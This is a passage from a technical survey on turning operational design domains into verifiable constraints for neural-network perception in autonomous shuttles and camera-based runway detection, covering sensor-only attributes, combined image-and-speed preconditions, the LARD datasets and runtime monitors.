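This argument is persuasive when the box of inputs is wide and someone has checked its contents. It is weak for a range like ±0.01, where the set is hardly richer than a norm ball. It also supports counterexamples better than proofs. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by recreating the scene in the simulator or staging it in the park and seeing the network fail once. Akinwande and colleagues cite earlier work in which failures found in such learned models also occurred in real systems. A proof can't be confirmed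 this way, because the network may still miss a pedestrian that the generator can't draw.

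## Attributes with no counterpart in the pixels

Physical models and image generators only help with attributes that affect the image. A generator cannot draw a phone signal, a bylaw or the average wind over the past ten minutes. PAS 1883:2020 contains many attributes like these. They are missing from the image for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what the constraint can apply to instead of the pixels.

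| Why the image does not show the attribute | Examples from PAS 1883 | What can carry the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves no optical trace | V2X link, satellite positioning, air temperature | A receiver or a thermometer |
| It is a legal or administrative status | Geofenced area, traffic management zone, region | A map and the vehicle's position |
| It exists only over time | Traffic volume, flow rate, mean wind, vehicle speed | A sequence of frames, a counter or a speed sensor |
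| It barely changes the image | Ice, depth of standing water | A road-surface sensor, a weather station or a friction map |

If nobody can measure an attribute, the engineer has to state its limit as an assumption in the safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe to operate. BSI requires the driving system to monitor ODD attributes while it drives, but lets a safety operator or dispatcher do this during trials. For the Capri shuttle, the assumption "no ice on the path" could rest on someone inspecting the path every morning.

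### Radio links, positioning and temperature

V2X is wireless communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or anything else. BSI classifies it by technology (cellular, satellite or short-range Wi-Fi) and lists GPS, Galileo and GLONASS under positioning. Losing a connection does not change the pixels, but the receiver can measure signal strength and delay. A limit on either can be written as an interval on the measured value, like the input constraints for ACAS Xu.

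Other constraints may depend on the same link. BSI notes that some vehicles receive ODD attribute values from sensors outside the vehicle. If a rain gauge at the park entrance sends its readings to the shuttle by radio, losing the connection also leaves the shuttle without a value for rainfall.

A camera image sometimes shows the cause of a poor satellite signal, though not the signal itself. Sural, Naren and Rajkumar point out in *ContextVLM* that tunnels block satellite signals completely, while tall buildings hide some satellites and reflect the signals of others. They suggest that a vehicle in a tunnel track its position from lane markings and inertial sensors. Excluding tunnels and streets with tall buildings from the ODD would be a crude substitute for a limit on positioning quality, because reception in the same street varies as the satellites move, and a nearby transmitter can cause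 interference even where no buildings are visible.

A thermometer supplies the air temperature, and a thermal camera can add information about surface temperature to the image. In *Tracking the Invisible*, Yang and Bos (2026) added a thermal infrared channel to colour images to find wheel tracks on snow-covered roads that look almost featureless in colour alone. Each pixel then has four values instead of three, and the observation process has to model heat radiation as well as light.

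### Boundaries that exist only on a map

BSI's zones include geofenced areas, traffic management zones, school zones, and regions or states. Two photographs taken a few metres apart, on either side of a zone boundary, can be almost identical. A sign may mark the boundary, but the zone's rules still apply when a parked van hides the sign.

The constraint should therefore apply to the vehicle's position. If the zone is a convex polygon on a map, being inside it means satisfying a few linear inequalities on two coordinates, which any verifier accepts.

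Position readings contain errors, and how a constraint should allow for them depends on its purpose. Suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 5 m. An ODD monitor, which checks during operation whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, should accept only readings at least 5 m inside the boundary, because the vehicle may be closer to the edge than the reading indicates. A precondition for a proof has to include readings up to 5 m outside the boundary, because a vehicle inside the zone could produce them. Using the monitor's narrower limits in the proof would leave out permitted states.

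The map must also be current, including any hours when a zone's rules apply. If satellite positioning fails, the vehicle needs another source of position to check the geofence.

### Quantities that need more than one frame

A single image can show how many people are on a path, but not how many pass per hour. Suppose 20 people are spread along 100 m. If they all walk in the same direction at 1.4 m/s, about 1,000 people pass any point every hour. If they are standing still to watch a street performer, the flow is zero. Tracking people across several frames distinguishes the two cases, and a roadside counter can measure the flow over a longer period.

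The vehicle's own speed is just as hard to read from one frame. For a camera 1.5 m above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a mark on the path 10 m ahead appears 150 pixels below the horizon. Within a single 5 ms exposure, the mark smears by less than half a pixel whether the shuttle travels at 5 m/s or 6 m/s. Between frames at 30 frames per second, it moves about 2.5 pixels at 5 m/s and 3.1 pixels at 6 m/s, so two frames can reveal the speed if software locates the mark precisely. However, using two frames doubles the number of pixel values in the verifier's input, while a speed sensor adds only one number.

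A sequence of frames is not a practical way to measure average wind speed. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames, and the only evidence of wind in them might be moving branches. An anemometer can measure the ten-minute average, but the result depends on its location. The wind categories that BSI suggests refer to measurements 10 m above open, flat ground. A sensor on the roof of a shuttle among trees would be measuring under different conditions, and the shuttle's own motion would also affect the reading. The engineer has to name the weather station that the Capri limit of 15 m/s refers to, or allow a margin for the difference between rooftop and standard measurements.

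### Ice and the depth of water

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Feasibility Evaluation of Groove-Filling Thermochromic Polyurea Composites for Low-Temperature Visual Warning*, note that black ice, a clear film that can look like water, forms in irregular patches. Water depth is also hard to see, and according to *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges*, nobody can effectively predict the depth of muddy water on a road. The Capri limits on ice and standing water therefore depend on differences that a camera may not record.

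Optical road sensors that use infrared spectroscopy can measure grip better than an ordinary camera. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) used these sensors to label 48,791 images from Finnish roadside cameras, then trained a network to predict the sensor's reading from the image. The network's average error was 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.11 in the sensor's own units of grip. That is accurate enough to tell a dry road from a very slippery one in most cases. But if the true grip is 0.1, an error of 0.11 could double the estimate and halve the predicted braking distance. Some of the error may come from the labels, since a few cameras were as much as 1.5 km from their sensor. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) avoids this problem by using a camera and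 an optical sensor mounted on the same vehicle.

*Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* explains that a thermal camera cannot easily distinguish a frozen road from a merely cold one because it measures only surface temperature.

The tyres provide more direct evidence of friction, but often too late. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that a vehicle can generally observe the available friction only at the limit of the tyres' grip. His method therefore works on recorded drives. It estimates the tyre forces, keeps the points where the tyres slipped strongly, and fits a friction curve along the route. Other vehicles could then receive the resulting map. So far he has validated the method only in simulation, and a map may not show ice that formed after the drive.

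In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) tried to detect slippery roads without needing strong wheel slip, by classifying two- to four-second windows of wheel speeds, torques and accelerations. Their better model recognised 98% of the windows from dry or damp roads and 92% of those from snow or ice. These figures may be too high, because overlapping windows from the same drive could appear in both the training and test data. The expected delay is about three seconds, in which a shuttle at 5 m/s travels 15 m. They left out wet roads, partly because they couldn't measure the thickness of the water film.

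An engineer can also replace "no ice" with a stricter condition that is easier to check. *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost* describes Canadian road weather stations that monitor pavement temperature and humidity. *Predicting black ice-related accidents with probabilistic modeling using GIS-based Monte Carlo simulation* identifies bridges, tunnel entrances and shaded roads as typical locations. A rule that stops the shuttle whenever the coldest part of the path is below 3 °C would exclude many safe mornings, but someone could verify it with a thermometer. The 3 °C threshold is only an illustration and would need justification in the safety case.

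Lee and colleagues propose changing the road so that low temperatures show up in the pixels. They developed a filler for pavement grooves that turns darker and redder in the cold, and tested it in the laboratory at about −6 °C. A red groove would indicate cold, but not necessarily ice.

### Preconditions on an image and a measurement

A precondition can constrain measurements such as speed as well as the image. BSI's example of a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain shows why this is necessary. A photograph taken in rain at 30 mph can be almost identical to one taken in rain at 60 mph. An image-only precondition has to admit the first because the ODD permits 30 mph in rain, so it has no way to exclude 60 mph.

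The rule can, however, be a precondition on the pair (x, v), where x is the image and v is the speed in mph:

P(x, v) = (x ∈ X_dry and v ≤ 70) or (x ∈ X_rain and v ≤ 40).

X_dry contains the images that can occur without rain, and X_rain contains the images that can occur with rain. A verifier can handle the condition "in X_dry or in X_rain" as two separate queries, one for each set.

Suppose the network detects obstacles 80 m ahead, and the property is that the car can stop before reaching them. Once the brakes act, the car travels v²/(2μg) before stopping, where v is its initial speed converted to metres per second and g = 9.81 m/s². The grip coefficient μ is the largest braking force divided by the vehicle's weight. Kurczyński and Zuska (2022), in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, cite values of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry asphalt and 0.5 to 0.7 for wet asphalt.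 The table uses the lower end of each range.

| Weather | Speed | Grip | Braking distance | Permitted by the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70 mph | 0.7 | 71 m | Yes |
| Rain | 40 mph | 0.5 | 33 m | Yes |
| Rain | 70 mph | 0.5 | 100 m | No |

If the precondition constrains only the image, the proof has to cover driving at 70 mph in rain, and it fails on that state even though the ODD excludes it. Constraining the image and speed together rules out that state, and both permitted cases pass.

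Light drizzle can still cause a false alarm. An image with no visible drops may belong to both X_dry and X_rain, so P allows 70 mph for that image even if drizzle is falling. Adding a rain-gauge reading r to the input resolves this, because the speed limit can then depend on r instead of the image. The image and the reading must also match, or the verifier will consider a dry scene paired with a reading of 10 mm/h. Verifying the composition of the observation process and the network keeps the image and the reading consistent, since the same r determines both the image and the speed limit.

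In the braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues analysed, each grid cell already combines images with a speed range. A monitor for runway images uses position data in a similar way. One extra number hardly enlarges an input with thousands of pixels, but it can add a dimension to the grid, which multiplies the number of cells.

### One image, two correct responses

An attribute can be invisible to the camera and still change what the vehicle should do. Suppose the Capri shuttle travels at 5 m/s and a pedestrian is 6 m ahead. On a wet path with a grip of 0.5, the shuttle stops in about 2.5 m. Kurczyński and Zuska cite a grip of 0.06 to 0.17 for roads with a mixture of ice and snow, which gives a braking distance of 7.5 to 21 m. If black ice is as slippery as this mixture, the shuttle hits the pedestrian, although the camera image may be the same as on the wet path.

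Kurczyński and Zuska also tested a minibus on dry asphalt, wet asphalt and black ice. The ice substantially lengthened the braking distance, but a wet surface without puddles made little difference. A path that looks wet may therefore have almost as much grip as a dry one, or far less if it is black ice.

An engineer proving that "the network reports the pedestrian" can leave ice out of the input set without weakening the proof if the ice doesn't change the image, because the correct answer is the same with or without ice. But the correct answer for "the shuttle brakes early enough" depends on grip. In Yang and Rinard's notation, ice changes the ground truth λ(s) but not the set of possible images g(s), so a network that receives only the image can't be right in both cases unless it always brakes early enough for ice.

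A proof of detection therefore does not by itself establish that the shuttle will not hit anyone. The Capri ODD excludes ice, so a proof for the ODD may assume that there is none, but something other than the camera has to confirm this. The problem also affects production vehicles. Hariharan and colleagues report that automatic emergency braking systems calculate the time to collision as if the road were dry, to avoid false positives.

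One solution is to assume the lowest plausible grip at all times. At a grip of 0.06, the shuttle would have to slow to 2 m/s to stop within 3.4 m, which may be acceptable in a park but not on a road. Another is to give the braking controller a friction measurement with a proven error bound. Legal attributes raise the same issue, because an empty street can require a different speed if it is in a school zone, even with no sign in view.

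### What vision-language models read from images

Vision-language models can look for an attribute in an image without training on examples of it, so they offer some evidence of how much of an ODD a camera image reveals. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 232 concepts, most drawn from ISO 34503 or vehicle development, with ten images per concept. The models had to choose the labels that applied from a list.

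The table gives recall, the share of images for which the model named the labelled concept. Trigger conditions are properties of the environment that can cause difficulties, such as hard-to-read signs.

| Category | Concepts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 55 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 96 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
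| Signs | 27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 42 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All | 232 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Ünal and colleagues report results by category rather than by concept, but they name some weaknesses. Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and localised road damage, while Molmo performed poorly on the number of lanes, damage and bad weather. The three stronger models differ little in the weather row. Maverick's lead over GPT-4o is about six of the 120 images.

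The test favoured the models in some ways. Ünal and colleagues chose images that show each concept unambiguously, mostly in daylight, and left out pedestrians, vehicles and other moving elements. This ruled out attributes such as a V2X link, which no photograph shows. Each image also had only one label, so the test could not count false reports. On a second dataset with coarser, more common classes, recall rose to between 0.91 and 0.98, but precision, the share of reports that were correct, was only 0.46 to 0.82. A false report could make a vehicle stop unnecessarily in traffic.

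A model can miss a concept even when the image contains the information needed to identify it. GPT-4o's recall on the same images ranged from 0.22 to 0.73, depending only on the instructions. Recall was lowest when the model had to identify the type of road and then choose among labels that suited it, because a mistake in the first step carried over. It was highest when separate prompts covered each category and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

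Sural and colleagues report a much higher figure, over 95% accuracy on 24 yes/no questions such as whether it is snowing or the vehicle is in a tunnel. These categories are much broader, and most are absent from any one image, so a model that always answered "no" would usually be right. Most of the dataset's labels also came from other vision-language models. Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026) warn that tests of driving models leave out many combinations of ODD conditions, which makes the measured failure rates unreliable.

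Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a model to be the only onboard ODD monitor. They recommend offline uses, such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct the model's mistakes.

Such a model cannot supply the precondition for a proof either, because it would leave out images it fails to recognise, as any trained classifier would. The set of images it defines would also change with the wording of the prompt, and a verifier would have to analyse a model far larger than the network being checked.

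## A worked case from aviation: runway detection

Landing an aircraft by camera is simpler than driving through a park, because the network has only one kind of object to find, the runway, and international rules govern how runways are marked. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) documents the translation of the ODD for such a system, from the geometry of a landing to a dataset of images. The team had to narrow the original ODD several times in the process.

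The camera sits on the aircraft's nose. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. Cappi and colleagues deal only with the network that draws the box.

### The approach cone

The ODD begins as six ranges, which together define the approach cone.

| Parameter | Range |
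|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the runway's axis | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The aiming point is on the runway's centreline, 300 m beyond the threshold (the line marking the start of the runway). The ODD is a box in these six parameters but a cone in physical space, because most of its limits are angles. At 3 nautical miles, the aircraft may be up to 389 m to either side of the centreline and between 213 and 369 m high. At the near end, it must be within about 10 m of the centreline.

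The Capri ODD has no comparable limits on where on the path the shuttle is or which way it faces. With the approach cone, an engineer needs only the camera's focal length to convert the ranges into pixel positions using the projection formula. For an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, the focal length is 887 pixels. If the aircraft is 4° to one side and its nose points 10° the wrong way, the aiming point appears 14° from the centre of the image, or about 221 pixels. Vertically, it can be anywhere from 59 pixels below the centre to 90 pixels above it. Roll then rotates these positions around the centre by up to 10°.

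Six parameters are still too many for exhaustive tiling, as in the Capri example.

### The draft standard behind the method

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted its definition of an ODD from J3016. J3016 defines the ODD of a driving automation system or feature, whereas EASA defines the ODD of an "AI/ML constituent", a component inside a larger system. A landing system and the neural network inside it can therefore have different ODDs.

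The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, being written jointly by SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, uses the same concept. Engineers first define the operating environment of the whole system and then derive an ODD for the ML constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For a vision system, Cappi and colleagues call the constituent's ODD the image-level ODD.

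An image-level ODD lists parameters with a type, a range and, where it matters, a distribution. For example, if a system must work in both mist and bright sun, engineers might translate the weather into ranges for image contrast and brightness. They would have to justify that substitution, which is not easy for mist because its effect on contrast depends on distance.

EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave an earlier target of June 2026, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It will also go no higher than assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous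 or catastrophic, and landing an aircraft by camera may well be one of them.

EASA's regulations are not final either. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had published a first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to comments on it.

### How the domain shrank

The cone says nothing about the runway itself, so Cappi and colleagues added three conditions.

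1. The runway has a "piano", the row of white stripes just after the threshold.
2. The aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway.
3. The runway is fully visible, with nothing in front of it.

The second condition is needed because an object detector can find runways but cannot determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft is supposed to land on. Other runways may still appear in the image, as long as the aircraft is not in their cones.

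Taken literally, the third condition, on visibility, excludes the near end of the cone. The aiming point is 300 m beyond the threshold, so an aircraft 148 m before the aiming point has already crossed the threshold, and two of the runway's corners are behind it.

At this stage, Cappi and colleagues describe the image-level ODD as the infinite set of all images that could occur during a landing on a very large set of runways. This is a verbal description of the feasible input set, and they call it unexploitable.

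The last restriction limited the ODD of the whole landing system to clear daylight because of the source of the images. Labelling enough real photographs would have cost too much, so they generated images with Google Earth Studio, which cannot simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a second source and described the restriction as obsolete, but their published checks still apply only to clear daylight.

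This reverses the usual order, in which the ODD determines what data engineers collect. The draft standard allows such changes because it treats the translation as iterative, and stating the restriction is far better than leaving fog out of the dataset without disclosing it. But a reader who sees only the final ODD might assume that the aircraft or its camera can't handle cloud, which nobody has tested.

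### Expert concepts

For everything the geometry doesn't cover, Cappi and colleagues ask experts what a person looks for when identifying a runway. They sort the answers into four tiers.

| Tier | Role in detection | Examples for a runway |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | If one is missing, the object is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear edge against the surroundings, main markings |
| Secondary | Supports a detection but may be missing | Control tower, taxiways, tyre marks |
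| Tertiary | Should make no difference | Colour of the vegetation, mountains, lakes, buildings |
| Quaternary | Shows that the object is something else | Cars, central divider and traffic signs on a motorway |

The tiers are meant to guide checks on the trained network as well as the choice of images. Explainability methods estimate which parts of an image led to a detection. If a network detects runways partly from the colour of the grass, it relies on a tertiary concept, and the developers should change the training data or retrain the network. The network may use tyre marks as a clue, but it must also detect runways that have none.

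How useful the primary tier is depends on distance. At 3 nautical miles, a runway 45 m wide spans only about 7 pixels in the image described above, and a piano stripe 1.8 m wide spans about a third of a pixel. A motorway of similar width also has a long shape and clear edges, so when the stripes can't be resolved, the remaining primary concepts can't distinguish it from a runway. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added the quaternary tier to address false detections, although cars and traffic signs are just as hard to see from that distance. Whether the runway has a piano also can't be checked in a distant image and has to come from an airport database.

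As with pedestrians, none of these descriptions gives a verifier a precondition. The tertiary tier comes closest to a formal property, namely that two images of the same runway with different surroundings should produce the same box. For a single photograph, a verifier could let the pixels around the runway vary and check that the box stays in place. It would also need a rule to stop those pixels from forming a second runway.

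### Data quality requirements

Cappi and colleagues have no formula for the set of images, so they place four requirements on a sample of it. The sample is their dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), which combines synthetic images with frames from real landing videos.

- **Source suitability.** The image source must be appropriate for the task. For synthetic images, this means comparing them with what a real camera records, which Cappi and colleagues leave to future work.
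- **Completeness.** The data must cover the ODD. They plotted the aircraft positions and found that the training images spanned the whole cone. The airports are spread around the world, with surroundings that include grass, snow, water and cities.
- **Representativeness.** Each parameter must cover its full range and follow the specified distribution. They compared the training and test sets on the position of the runway in the image and the shape and size of its box. For distance, they compared the synthetic and real images within the test set.
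- **Accuracy.** The labels must be correct. The generator projects the runway's known corners into each synthetic image, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

The comparisons showed some problems with the dataset. It has few very large boxes, which could make the network less reliable just before touchdown. In the real images, the runway tends to be lower and further to the right, probably because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits.

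The representativeness check is weak because it assumes that the test set represents the image-level ODD. If both sets lack wet runways, their distributions can still match. All four requirements also concern a finite number of images, so meeting them supports a statistical claim about performance but not a proof for every image in the domain.

### Training images outside the ODD

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) later checked LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images against the cone and found only 7,868 of them, about 64%, inside it.

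This is consistent with the completeness check, since a dataset can cover the whole cone and also contain thousands of images from outside it. The draft standard calls for traceability from the ODD to the data and from the data back to the ODD. Tracing the data back to the ODD would have exposed the problem. A short program can do this check because the parameters are numbers stored with each image. An attribute such as "vegetation" would be much harder to check.

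Dario and colleagues removed the images taken from outside the cone and trained a small detector on the rest. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some from outside the cone. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on about 20% of images.

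They added three monitors, each of which can reject an image.

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are inside the cone, on the assumption that satellite positioning and inertial sensors supply them.
- The image monitor computes four image statistics (brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects values that were rare in training.
- The network monitor compares values from the detector's last layer with those it produced for correct detections in training.

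The figures in the table are shares of the 2,212 images, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the other two columns.

| Monitors | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Network | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

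The ODD monitor reduced undetected errors from 20.2% to 15.6% of all images, but mostly by accepting fewer images. It rejected about a fifth of them, and the detector was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% overall. Rejecting the same number at random would have worked nearly as well. With all three monitors, the system rejected 41% of the images and still accepted about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

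The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the boundary within which the developers vouch for the detector, not to predict errors, and the detector evidently works about as well slightly outside the cone as inside it. The error rate of nearly 20% among the images the monitor accepted is more worrying, because enforcing the ODD can't correct the detector's errors inside it.

### Fog that the ODD monitor cannot detect

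In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the images with five artificial effects, including fog, at three severity levels. The fog effect came from a corruption benchmark and has no specified visibility in metres. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor would have accepted the same images as before.

However, the written ODD excludes fog. Dario and colleagues had reduced it to the cone because LARD's records contain no weather information. Foggy images were therefore outside the written ODD but inside the monitored one, so it was left to the image monitor to catch them. In the densest fog, it rejected almost 95% of images, although the detector was still right on 71% of the full set. Those rejections count as false alarms in the experiment, but they are correct under the written ODD.

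A visibility sensor at the airport would let the ODD monitor apply the written rule directly. Using image statistics instead avoids the extra sensor but replaces the stated limit with one derived from the training data.

### What LARD 2.0 changed

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) revised both the dataset and the ODD in *LARD 2.0*. They say the first version's sampling produced unrealistic landings and describe the new cone as tighter, but most of the new ranges are wider than those Cappi and colleagues published.

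| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 148 m to 5.6 km before the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km before the threshold |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −5.2° to −1.8° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°, falling to ±18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30°, then ±15° from 4.5 km and ±10° from 2.5 km |

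The new near limit removes the conflict with the visibility condition. The limits on yaw and roll now depend on distance, much as the speed limit in BSI's example depends on rain, so the ODD is a union of three boxes.

A larger change extends the ODD to airports with several runways. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with at least two runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, so the original restriction excluded most of the intended market. They now decide for each runway in an image whether the aircraft is inside its cone, so the same image can be inside the ODD for one runway and outside it for another. An aircraft 5 km out, midway between two parallel runways 400 m apart, is inside both cones, and the detector should report both runways and leave the choice between them to another part of the system.

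They also introduced an "Extended ODD" for cases in which a parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. One reason is that the image sources place the same runway in slightly different positions, so an aircraft near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one source and outside it in another. Another reason is that rolling the aircraft and then changing its pitch also alters its yaw relative to the runway, so a specification with three separate angle ranges also has to define how the angles combine.

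The boundary was hard to learn from images, since the view from 2.9° off the centreline is almost the same as the view from 3.1°. A detector trained to report only runways inside the ODD still reported 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the extended band. As with a geofence, checking the measured position is a better way to enforce such a limit.

LARD 2.0 uses images from five sources, and comparing them also provides evidence about unlisted variables. Bougacha and colleagues gave each source the same list of aircraft positions, so most of the differences between the images come from textures, lighting and the shape of the terrain. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. The six ranges alone therefore do not determine what the network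 has to handle. LARD 2.0 still requires clear weather, because some of the sources cannot render anything else.

### Names for data near and beyond the boundary

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues developed categories for the data a network may encounter, and they intend the new standard to use them (*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, 2023). The table applies these categories to the approach cone.

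| Category | Meaning | Example for a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | 2 nautical miles out, on the centreline |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Lateral angle of exactly 4° |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Greatest distance, full roll and full yaw |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Lateral angle of 6° |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | 3.5 nautical miles recorded as 3.5 km |
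| Novelty | Inside according to the listed parameters, but an unlisted one should exclude it | Inside the cone, in fog, when the ODD lists only the cone |

Some corner cases within an ODD's limits can't occur. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off ODD that allows altitudes up to 15,000 feet and speeds from zero. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet satisfies both limits, but no airport has a runway that high. A verifier that treats the two ranges as a box would still check this state and might report a failure there.

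Novelty is the most dangerous category because a monitor may have no way to recognise it. Kaakai and colleagues argue that engineers would have included the missing parameter in the ODD if they could detect it during operation. In the fog experiment, a foggy approach is novelty for a monitor that receives only the six position and orientation values. If the monitor also received a visibility reading, the approach would be an ordinary outlier.

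The categories also depend on the choice of ODD. In the take-off example, the constituent has to work at airports down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but such airports provide too little data to train a model. The model's ODD therefore starts at sea level, and the constituent handles lower airports by other means. Cappi and colleagues could have treated bad weather similarly, by keeping it in the landing system's ODD and assigning it to an instrument other than the camera.

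### What carries over to roads

A carmaker could copy the first step almost unchanged. A network that finds the lane needs ranges for the vehicle's distance from the lane centre, its heading, and its pitch and roll. The projection formula then gives the possible positions of the markings. It would also be useful to define separate ODDs for the vehicle and its network, and to label each object separately, as LARD 2.0 does with runways. For the Capri shuttle, each pedestrian could be inside or outside the detector's domain depending on distance and on how much of the body is visible.

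Measuring the vehicle's position is harder on a road. An error of a few metres hardly matters at 3 nautical miles, where the approach cone is 777 m wide, but it makes the check useless in a lane 3.7 m wide. A car could measure its offset with the camera, but the ODD monitor would then depend on the same images as the network it is supposed to protect.

The larger difference is that runways are standardised. They have prescribed markings and known locations, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry could reduce a runway to two parallel lines in *NNLander-VeriF*. Pedestrians have no prescribed appearance. The primary concepts would probably be a head, a torso and legs, but a person behind a pushchair may show no legs, and the rule that one missing concept rules out the object would then dismiss a real person. Occlusion can't be excluded in a park with hedges and other visitors.

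Narrowing the ODD is also easier in aviation. If a camera system works only in clear daylight, pilots and instrument landing systems can handle the other landings. The Capri ODD includes rain, snow and night, and a shuttle restricted to the weather in LARD would be out of service for much of a London winter.

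## Domains derived from data

The translations described so far start with a written ODD and work towards images. Engineers can also collect data first and draw a boundary around the data points, which can be attribute values, images, or a network's activations on images.

### Bounding an inner layer of the network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues bounded the values inside a network. Their test case, a network developed by Audi, takes a camera image and outputs the vehicle's next waypoint. They wanted to prove properties such as "when the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

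The simplest precondition allows every pixel to take any brightness from 0 to 1. The resulting set contains every feasible image, but Cheng and colleagues report that verification always finds counterexamples unlike anything a camera records on a road, such as images without texture. Experts reject these counterexamples, so the verification result is useless.

Their proof instead starts at a layer close to the output, which has far fewer values than the image has pixels.

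1. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer. One neuron might range from −0.1 to 0.6.
2. Train a small second network, the characteriser, to recognise from these neurons whether the road bends to the right.
3. Use a verifier to search the recorded ranges for neuron values at which the characteriser reports a right-hand bend and the remaining layers suggest steering far to the left. If there are none, the property holds for all values in the ranges.

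Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. For example, suppose the layer has two neurons, a and b, and the network steers by b − a, where a positive result means right. Three images of right-hand bends give the pairs (0.1, 0.3), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.7). The separate ranges also admit (0.6, 0.3), which steers left. In all three images, b − a was between 0.1 and 0.2, so adding this constraint excludes that false alarm.

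Using images from one section of the German A9 motorway, researchers proved that a neural network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on such a bend, and suspect the network itself is the main reason.

For other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that layers near the output discard information irrelevant to the network's task. Many ODD attributes could disappear in the same way. If snowfall has no effect on the suggested waypoint, for example, the last layers may contain no trace of it.

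### Why the proof is conditional

The A9 images are only a sample, so a new image may give a neuron a value of 0.7 when that neuron never exceeded 0.6 in training. The proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and colleagues accept the proof on the condition that a monitor checks the neurons during operation and raises a warning when a value falls outside the recorded set. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) also describes the guarantee as conditional on every monitored value staying within its range.

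The monitor has to check every constraint used in the proof, including those on differences between neurons, for every frame. The vehicle must also switch to a safe response before acting on an output the proof doesn't cover. If these requirements are met, the recorded set need not contain every value that can occur inside the ODD. A missing value triggers an alarm, so too little training data makes the vehicle less available, but the guarantee still holds.

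Wider ranges cause fewer alarms but make the property harder to prove. Monitors of this kind must enclose the values from every image in the dataset, so a single corrupted image can widen a range enough to make the proof fail.

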